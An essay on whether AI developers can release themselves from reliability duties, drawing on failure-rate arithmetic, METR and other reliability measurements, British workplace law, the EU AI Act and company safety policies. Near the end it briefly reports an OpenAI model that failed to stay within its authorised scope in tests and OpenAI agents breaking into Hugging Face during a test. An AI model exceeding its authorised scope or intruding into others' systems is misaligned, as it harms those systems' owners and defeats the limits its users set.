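A developer can escape the requirement "If you want to be trusted, keep the system reliable" by no longer aiming to be trusted. But "If you deploy the system, keep it reliable" applies once the developer has deployed the system, just as "If you promise, keep your promise" applies once someone has promised, so losing interest doesn't release the developer.

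People often make promises to gain some advantage, and they are still bound when the advantage disappears. This is a reply to the objection that, because the developer deployed the checker only to make money, everything that follows from deployment depends on the developer's aims.

The developer can end the requirement by withdrawing the system, much as the ferry operator can close her line. Stopping overnight might be wrong, though, because the pharmacies would have nobody to do the checking. Frye advises teams to ask before launch when they would "pull the plug", and the answer depends partly on what would replace the system. Suppose the pharmacies handle 50 dangerous prescriptions a day, a faulty checker misses five, and the overworked staff would miss 20. It is then better to leave the checker on, with a warning, while the pharmacies hire people. Once the staff would miss only two or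 three, the developer should switch the checker off.

A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can no longer shut the system down, because anyone can keep a copy and go on using it. The developer can still publish corrections and warnings, but it has to do most of the work of making the system reliable before release.

### One chance in a million, a million times

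If each use of a system carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over a million uses is about 63% (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). After ten million uses it is above 99.99%. To bring the chance over a million uses down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk per use to about one in 100 million.

The main views about risk and duty give very different verdicts on whether to deploy such a system:

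| View | What it requires of the developer |
|---|---|
| Any chance of harming an innocent person is too much | Never deploy |
| No act may carry more than a 5% chance of harm | Deploy if each use is a separate act, but not if the release is a single act |
| No person may face more than a 5% chance of harm | May deploy, to any number of people |
| Intentional harm is forbidden | Nothing, since nobody intends the harm |
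| Harm has a large but finite weight | Deploy if the benefits outweigh one expected harm per million uses |
| Recklessness is forbidden | Take the precautions that the danger reasonably calls for |

The second row raises Jackson and Smith's problem again, with a million uses in place of two shots. Because the developer releases the system once, there seems to be only one act, with a 63% chance of harm. But it would be strange if the developer could escape the limit by approving each use separately. The third row avoids this difficulty, but it would let the developer expose a billion people to the same small risk, even though the developer could expect to injure about a thousand of them.

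Finite weights fit the case better. If the checker prevents 40 serious injuries in every million prescriptions and causes one, the developer may deploy it, and probably should. It still has to consider whether it could make the checker safer. Suppose each injury costs the developer $2 million in compensation and lost customers, and halving the risk would cost $1.5 million per million prescriptions. The improvement would save the developer only $1 million on average, so it has no financial reason to make it. The duty not to harm may still require the improvement, because the developer's financial loss doesn't measure how bad an injury is for the patient. Applying the ban on recklessness also requires weighing the harm to patients against the cost of reducing the risk.

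The figure of 63% assumes that the uses are independent, and for AI systems they often aren't. Pan and colleagues report evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the wrong answer. Suppose that each update of the checker has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw, and that a flawed version harms one patient in 1,000. The risk per use is still one in a million, and the expected number of injuries over a million uses is still one. But the chance that anyone is injured falls from 63% to about 0.1%, and a flawed update would injure about a thousand people. Most people would find this at least as worrying, even though the chance of any injury is much lower, and it gives the developer a strong reason to release updates to a few pharmacies first.

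Even a strict reliability target can still allow catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If an AI system met that target and ran for a million hours a day across all its users, it would reach a billion hours in under three years. Its developer should expect about one catastrophe in that time.

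### How reliable are current systems?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete 80% of the time. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, this was at the limit of what METR could test, so the true figure may be higher. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours in the version of METR's chart that Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

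In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on a 50% success threshold doesn't show whether a model performs reliably. He is right that few people would want a pharmacist who was correct half the time. But the 50% figure applies to 16-hour tasks, and most uses are far shorter, so it doesn't mean that the model fails in half of its uses.

METR fits a logistic curve to a model's results on a hundred or so software tasks, which is too few to estimate failure rates as low as one in a million. If the curve passes through 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours, the odds of success double each time the task length halves. Extrapolating from this, the model would fail about once in a thousand attempts at a task that takes a person one minute (odds of 960 to 1), and once in a million only if the task took a person about six hundredths of a second. To be 95% confident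 that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

Measurements on long tasks are uncertain too. METR's January 2026 test suite included only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

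Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways, acknowledged by METR, that test tasks also differ from ordinary work: a computer scores every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for a duty not to harm. A model that deletes a test file by mistake and recovers may still pass, but deleting a customer's only copy of a file would be a disaster. Failing a test also usually harms nobody.

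In newer results, models can complete longer tasks, but the gap between tests and ordinary work remains. METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, in November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

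Data from real use are rarer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models but 25% for writing the code that runs them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so the models may have improved less than the figures suggest.

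Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Both figures are far below the 4 hours in METR's tests, partly because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and they may need much longer than a specialist inside the company. The figures don't measure rates of harm, because researchers check the work and an unfinished experiment seldom injures anyone. But the checking is essential. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

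Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks for an airline. They gave each model every task five times, rephrased the instructions and made some of its tools fail. The newer models were much more accurate, but only slightly more reliable. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, though they handled broken tools well. The most recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

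However, the researchers' measure of reliability differs from the engineering one because they deliberately keep it separate from accuracy. For consistency, they take the share of attempts that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five times scores a perfect 1, even though it isn't reliable at all by the engineering definition. So the models have become more reliable in that they fail less often, but they are still nearly as hard to predict. The researchers used only two sets of tasks, relied on another AI model to judge violations, and didn't test Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

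Counting the accidents that reach the news doesn't give a rate of harm either. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures hardly ever include how often people used the system. Ten reported injuries would be alarming if people had used it a thousand times, but might be impressively few over a billion uses.

These results don't show whether an agent doing open-ended work without supervision causes serious harm less than once in a million uses. A developer that relies on such a figure therefore needs its own evidence, gathered under the conditions in which people will use the system.

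### Can anyone be bound to a reliability that nobody can achieve?

A developer can have a duty not to deploy an AI agent unless it is as dependable as an aircraft, even if nobody knows how to make one that dependable, because the developer can comply by not deploying it. The developer could fairly object to an unconditional duty to make the agent that dependable, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Similarly, an engineer who can't make a footbridge strong enough for lorries has no duty to strengthen it, but she does have a duty to keep lorries off it.

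The requirement has the form of Broome's O(p → q), where p is the developer deploying the system and q is the system being reliable enough. If the developer can't make the system reliable enough, it follows that the developer ought not to deploy it. The same inference caused trouble in Zach's case, but it is harmless here, as it was for the drinker who ought not to drive.

The reply works only if the required level of reliability is reasonable. Someone who demanded perfection could use the same reasoning to forbid every medicine and ferry. Withholding a system also does harm when the alternative is worse. If pharmacists working by hand let through five of every 100 dangerous combinations and the checker would let through one, patients are worse off without the checker. The developer can't excuse a bad system by saying that a better one is impossible, but it can point out that the system is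 better than what people would otherwise use.

A developer can also change a system's stated function or conditions instead of shelving it, because reliability is always relative to both. The developer could limit the checker to combinations it has tested thoroughly and have it refuse the rest, or require a pharmacist to confirm every result. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A developer that can't make its system reliable enough to work alone may therefore still be able to deploy it as an assistant, if the person checking its work has the time and knowledge to catch its mistakes.

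## Who can release a developer from a safety requirement?

If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, your friend can release you from the promise, but you can't release yourself. Safety requirements on companies also differ in who can lift them. Only a legislature can remove some, while the company itself can drop others. British workplace law is a good place to test whether stricter wording makes a requirement harder to escape, because it contains both absolute and flexible duties, and courts have had to work out what each requires.

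### The postman's bicycle

In July 1994 a postman called Stark was on his round in Hull when part of his bicycle's front brake broke and lodged in the front wheel, which locked and threw him over the handlebars. According to the judgment in *Stark v Post Office* (2000), the cause was either metal fatigue or a manufacturing defect, and "a perfectly rigorous examination" would not have found it. The Post Office usually replaced bicycles after ten years and this one was in its fourteenth, but the trial judge found no negligence and dismissed Stark's claim.

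Mr Stark appealed under a regulation that required employers to ensure that work equipment was "maintained in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair". The trial judge had taken this to mean mainly that the Post Office must run the best system of maintenance it could. The Court of Appeal held that it meant more, relying on an earlier case in which a lift's brake failed for reasons nobody could explain, although the owners had taken every practical step to keep it working. Lord MacDermott had held in that case that almost the same words describe "a result to be achieved rather than the means of achieving it". The Post Office was therefore in breach because the bicycle wasn't in working order when its brake broke.

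The Post Office's barrister had suggested softening the regulation by reading in "where possible" or "as far as is reasonably practicable", or by requiring employers only to take "the measures necessary". The judges refused all three because the regulation's drafters had reused language that courts had long treated as absolute. The House of Lords took the same view of the regulations that replaced it (All England Law Reports, 2009). An employer can't defend itself by arguing that the defect was hidden or that preventing it wasn't reasonably practicable.

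Lawyers call this duty absolute, but in the terms used so far it is strict, so it may or may not outweigh other considerations. Suppose a postman knowingly takes a bicycle with a bad brake because it is the only way to fetch a doctor in time. His employer would seem to be in breach, though hardly anyone would think the postman was wrong to take the bicycle.

The Post Office could have met its duty even though nobody could have found the flaw. The trial judge accepted that replacing the bicycle after ten years would have prevented the accident, and the Post Office could also have sent Mr Stark out on foot. The regulation works like a requirement not to hand out a bicycle unless it is sound, so employers who can't be sure a bicycle is sound take a risk when they hand it out.

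An employer that took a reasonable chance is still liable for the result because the rule has more to do with who pays for an injury than with who deserves blame. In the lift case, Lord Morton thought that Parliament had worded the duty this way to help injured workers. A worker who had to prove that his employer missed a particular precaution would often fail, especially if nobody knew why the machine broke. Under the absolute duty, he only has to prove that it broke and that this caused the accident.

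That defence works less well for punishment. Breaching the bicycle regulation was also a crime, even for careful employers. Under the older Factories Act, which covered the lift, an employer could be convicted only if it had failed to take all reasonable steps. It is much easier to justify making the Post Office compensate Mr Stark than convicting it because a piece of metal snapped.

### How much a mine owner must spend

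Most British safety duties are less demanding, requiring employers to make things safe only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the leading case on these words, a colliery timberman was killed when part of the side of a mine road gave way. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the law required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of its roads secure, unless the owner could prove that this wasn't reasonably practicable.

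The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and escapes liability only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The National Coal Board lost because its officials had never considered whether they could support this road, although more than half of the roads already had artificial supports.

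The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still bases its guidance on this test. To leave out a precaution, a duty-holder must be able to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly isn't. HSE gives no formula for cases between these extremes, but it holds that the greater the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before a precaution can be left out.

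The developer of the drug checker could halve the risk of injury for $1.5 million per million prescriptions, but would save only $1 million by doing so. HSE subtracts a company's own savings from the cost of a precaution, so the sacrifice is $500,000. If the improvement is worth a further $400,000 to patients, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A British inspector applying the workplace test would presumably still require it, because $500,000 isn't grossly out of proportion to $400,000.

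HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, on the grounds that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A flawed update that injures a thousand patients in a week would therefore count for more than a thousand separate injuries.

Unlike the bicycle duty, this duty isn't strict, because a good enough reason can excuse an unsafe mine road. But the mine owner, like the Post Office, can't release itself from its duty. It can't excuse itself by saying it can't afford a precaution, because HSE disregards a particular company's ability to pay. Nor is it enough that every other mine does the same, because HSE holds that even a universal industry practice may fall short of what the law requires.

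If a business couldn't exist in anything like its intended form without a certain dangerous design, HSE accepts that it can't stop the business by rejecting the design, and would consider only how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare. Most businesses can achieve their essential purpose in several ways, and using an AI agent as an assistant is often one of them, even if its developer might say that unsupervised work is the essence of the product.

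*The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, which replaced the rules in Mr Stark's case, contains both kinds of duty. Regulation 5 repeats the absolute duty of maintenance almost word for word. Regulation 18 requires the control systems of equipment to be safe only so far as is reasonably practicable, allowing for the faults expected in use. Regulation 11 falls between the two in strictness, requiring fixed guards around dangerous machinery wherever they are practicable and other protection where they aren't. An employer can therefore have duties of different strictness for the same machine. The ferry operator is mostly exempt because the regulations generally leave a ship's equipment to other rules.

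### What Parliament changed in 2013

Parliament has since made the absolute duty much less useful to people like Mr Stark. In 2011 a review by Professor Löfstedt found it potentially unfair that employers had to pay compensation even when they had done everything reasonable. Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed the right to sue for a breach of health and safety regulations, unless further regulations restore it in particular cases. Claimants under the affected legislation now have to prove negligence, according to the official *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*. Deka Chambers' *The abolition of civil liability in employer's liability claims* (2015) gives 1 October 2013 as the start date.

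Mr Stark had failed to prove negligence, so on the same facts he would now lose. In the 2013 Act, Parliament freed careful employers from having to compensate their workers for a breach, but it left the duty of maintenance as it was. Mr Stark's employer would therefore still be in breach, which can still be an offence.

Before 2013, even the people this duty protected could not waive it. An agreement to exclude or limit an employer's liability for breaching it had no effect unless regulations allowed it. A friend can release you from a promise to meet for lunch, but a postman could not release the Post Office from its duty by agreeing to bear the risk of a bad brake. The usual justification is that workers who need a job would feel pressure to sign such agreements, and a safety duty that they could sign away would soon disappear from most contracts.

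*The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* let the Defence Secretary exempt the armed forces from any of the regulations' requirements in the interests of national security. The exemption must be in writing, may carry conditions and a time limit, and can be withdrawn at any time. A duty that courts call absolute may therefore include a procedure for lifting it, but employers cannot lift it themselves.

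### What counts as appropriate in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this kind of regulation to AI. Its main rule about reliability is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means roughly that a system keeps working properly when something goes wrong. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, may use backups to achieve this, and the instructions they supply must state how accurate the system is.

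According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), only high-risk systems have a direct legal obligation of accuracy. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the use the provider sells it for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as systems that serve as safety components of regulated products. A provider whose system screens job applicants is therefore still bound even if it loses interest in reliability.

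Providers have some control over this trigger because they decide what a system is for. A 2026 amendment clarifies that systems which only assist users aren't automatically safety components, but this applies only if their failure creates no risk to health or safety. The drug checker creates such a risk when it misses a dangerous combination, so its developer can't rely on the clarification by calling it a tool that merely assists pharmacists.

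The word "appropriate" makes the duty hard to classify. A provider breaches it by falling short of the appropriate level, which sounds strict, but someone first has to decide what that level is. The European Commission's *Recital 74* gives two standards for this, the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and they can conflict. Suppose safe dispensing requires a checker that catches 99% of dangerous combinations, and the best one that anybody can build catches 90%. That checker meets the state-of-the-art standard but isn't good enough to sell for its intended purpose.

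The European Commission's *Article 9* suggests that the purpose should take precedence. It requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". If even the best available checker would leave an unacceptable risk, the fact that rivals do no better doesn't excuse the provider. It must limit the checker's use or keep it off the market, as it must under the duty to deploy a system only if it is reliable enough.

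Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The provider runs the risk management, so it will usually make the first judgment, though regulators may disagree later. Two provisions limit the provider's discretion. It must test the system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already defined. A developer that has committed to at most one missed combination in 1,000 can't decide after seeing the results that three are acceptable. The provider must also take account of data on how the system performs in use, so a risk that was acceptable at launch can turn out to be unacceptable.

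How much a provider must spend is less clear. Article 9 requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is closer to what is physically possible than to what is reasonably practicable, and it would oblige a provider to pay for any improvement engineers know how to make. But the same article covers only risks that may be "reasonably" mitigated or eliminated, and it calls for an appropriate balance in carrying out the requirements. These words probably allow a provider to take cost into account. If so, the duty is fairly close to the mine owner's, though without the settled rule that the cost must be grossly disproportionate.

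The Post Office's barrister asked the court to add "where possible" to the bicycle regulation, and the judges refused. The EU's legislators included a similar qualification from the start, "as resilient as possible". A provider whose system fails because of a fault nobody could have prevented would therefore have a much better defence than the Post Office had.

Researchers have complained that these provisions are vague. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the AI Act doesn't specify robustness well enough, and that it is unclear how far the technical standards meant to fill this gap will succeed. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting measures such as human oversight and technical robustness to different levels of risk. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both exam marking and power grids, since no single failure rate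 would suit both. But it leaves providers unsure whether they have complied, and can make violations hard for regulators to prove.

myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, lists a fine of €15 million or 3% of global turnover, and 3% is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A provider that cares only about money may treat reliability purely as a means of avoiding this fine. If improving reliability costs €400 million and the provider expects a fine of at most €300 million, it has no financial reason to make the improvements. But it still has a legal duty to make them, and the fine would punish it for breaching that duty without giving it permission to do so.

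### A duty that hasn't started yet

Nobody has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The drug checker would probably fall into the second group.

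The official reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have what they needed to comply. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU mentions delays in preparing the technical standards. White & Case likewise say the extra time gives businesses a chance to understand and apply standards and guidelines that are still being written. They add that the work required is much the same as before, and that the delay doesn't apply to other duties for these systems, such as the main transparency duties.

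There is a good case for not fining people under an unfinished standard, but the delay also harms the people the duty was meant to protect. A job applicant rejected by an unreliable system in 2027 is no better off because the standards were late. The postponement changes what regulators can enforce, but not the moral reasons for making systems reliable.

Like the British change of 2013, the postponement shows that legal duties can be lifted for reasons unrelated to whether the people they protect agree. In both cases a legislature acted on those people's behalf, and the change applied to every company in the same position. A single provider couldn't give itself more time, and it gained no advantage over its rivals when the legislature did.

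### A framework that companies can ignore

In the United States, by contrast, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats the first, "valid and reliable", as the basis for the others, which include safety, security and fairness. Its definition of reliability is essentially the one engineers use.

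A company that has adopted NIST's framework can drop it without anyone's permission, because NIST has described what trustworthy AI involves without requiring anyone to produce it. NIST hasn't said that reliability is morally optional by making the framework voluntary.

A voluntary standard can become binding when someone else relies on it. If a hospital's contract with the developer of the drug checker requires the developer to follow the NIST framework, the developer can no longer drop it at will. The hospital can release the developer without the consent of the patients, who have more to lose but aren't parties to the contract.

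### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The large AI developers have also written safety rules for themselves. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

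Anthropic mainly argued that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world no safer. If the others continue, the least careful of them set the pace, and the developer that paused has less influence over what happens next. This argument treats a pause as a means of preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and that goal doesn't oblige a developer to pause when pausing wouldn't serve it.

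This is a respectable argument about means, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, and any company in a race could use it. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and pausing is most expensive when rivals are close behind. If the pledge lapses when rivals are close, it binds Anthropic mainly when the company has the least reason to break it.

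Whether Anthropic was free to drop the pledge depends partly on whether it was a promise. The pledge may have led employees to join the company and made politicians less eager to regulate. If Anthropic deliberately assured them that it would pause, Scanlon's stricter principle implies that it couldn't release itself from the pledge. But the policy always included a procedure for changing it, so anyone who read it carefully knew that the pledge might not last. Anthropic owed these readers clear notice of the change, which it gave, but perhaps little more. This argument would be stronger if the company had talked about the procedure as often as the pledge.

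In British workplace law, too, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that a company may relax a higher standard of its own to the level the law accepts. The company must still meet that legal standard. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, however, no law required any developer to pause in the same circumstances.

California has tried to make such policies harder to ignore without dictating their contents. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change the framework but must publish the new version and justify any important change within 30 days. A developer can therefore still release itself from its own rule, but only by changing the rule openly.

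### When a rival behaves badly

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also commits to remaining more protective than the other developer.

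Those conditions make the clause more careful than a statement that OpenAI will do whatever its competitors do. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, so it can release itself from a requirement that binds it.

There is a real argument for such a clause when the danger comes from people who misuse AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies sell equally dangerous models. If neither has safeguards, there is a 2.2% chance that someone uses one of the models to cause a disaster this year. If only one has safeguards, the chance is still 2%, because most wrongdoers switch to the other model. If both have safeguards, the chance is close to zero. A company whose rival has no safeguards can therefore reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while the two together could reduce it by almost 2.2.

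Each company may then conclude that its own safeguards hardly matter. Unlike the three technicians with their alarms, both companies may be right about each other. The first company to restore its safeguards would pay the full cost and make little difference. A law that binds both companies removes this problem because it gives each a reason to expect the other to have safeguards too.

However, the argument hardly applies to reliability. If a rival's drug checker misses dangerous combinations, making yours worse doesn't protect the patients whose pharmacies use yours. It would be just as absurd for a mine owner to remove his roof props because a competitor had removed his. Being unreliable can lower a rival's costs, which may explain why a developer cuts corners, but it doesn't reduce what the developer's users have at stake.

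### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This is a serious failure of reliability for an agent. Someone who lets an agent tidy one folder needs it to leave the rest of the computer alone, however well it tidies that folder.

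OpenAI's decision not to go ahead doesn't prove that companies will keep to safety requirements when they can release themselves. OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead, and the EU's duties of robustness weren't yet in force. But the decision came about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and another such incident could have driven away customers and brought tougher laws. Concern for other people and concern for the company were both reasons for the same decision. Kant thought that no example could rule out a hidden fear of disgrace, and in this case OpenAI could have acted on that fear openly.

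The case is evidence that competitive pressure does not always prevail. A requirement that rests on a company's own aims can stop a release if those aims are strong enough. But nobody outside OpenAI had the power to block the release. If its managers decided a month later that the problem was tolerable, they could release the model without breaking any commitment to the public, as long as they followed the company's framework or changed it.

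### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord falls between a private policy and a law. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

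He may have a point. A promise can bind without a court to enforce it, and if each company gave the others an assurance they wanted, each owes it to the rest to do what it said. Leaving would then be a breach unless the others agreed to it. But the people who stand to be harmed by unreliable systems didn't sign. If all six companies released one another, these people would lose a protection they never had the power to insist on.

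An accord of this kind is also a sensible response to competition, because a company that won't employ outside auditors on its own may do so if it expects its main competitors to do the same. But the accord works only as long as the companies trust each other, and it doesn't cover those that didn't join. British law, by contrast, can hold a mine owner to his duty even if he never agreed to it and expects his rivals to cheat.

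### Whose means?

One could conclude that thinking of safety as a means is dangerous. Anthropic explained its pledge to pause as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and dropped it when it came to doubt that pausing would work. On this view, a company that had regarded pausing as a duty in its own right would have kept the pledge.

The evidence for this is thin. No comparable company made the same pledge as an absolute duty, so nobody knows whether such a company would have paused or decided it had a competing duty to stay in the race. Anthropic already presented safety as a means when it made the pledge in 2023, so that view alone can't explain why it dropped the pledge three years later. Closer competition and the lack of any law that would also have stopped its rivals explain the timing better, and under the instrumental argument those conditions justified a change.

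In British law, the absolute duty of maintenance was also a means to an end. Parliament used it to protect workers and spare them a difficult task in court, and removed part of it when it thought that part had become unfair. But the duty was never optional for the Post Office. As Lahno observed about promising, people can have a rule because it serves their aims, and the rule can still apply to each of them whatever his own aims are. A company can therefore drop a requirement it adopted for its own purposes when those purposes change or the requirement stops serving them, but it must wait for the legislature to lift one that serves the legislature's purposes, even if the company no longer cares about those purposes.

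Strict wording gives no such protection. A company can write "never" into its own policy and delete it the following year, while the mine owner can't release himself from his duty even though it includes a generous excuse.

| Requirement | Wording | Permitted excuse | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British duty to maintain work equipment | In efficient working order | None, even for a hidden defect | Parliament, or the Defence Secretary for the armed forces |
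| British duty in the mine case | Secure, unless not reasonably practicable | Grossly disproportionate cost | Parliament |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Probably limits on what is technically feasible or reasonable | The EU's legislators |
| NIST's framework | Valid and reliable | None needed, since it is voluntary | Any company that has adopted it |
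| Anthropic's pledge, until February 2026 | Pause if safety measures can't keep up | Depended on the version of the policy | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework, as of April 2025 | Safeguards before releasing high-risk systems | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, if it acknowledges the change publicly |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | None needed in law | In law, each company for itself; morally, perhaps only the signatories together |
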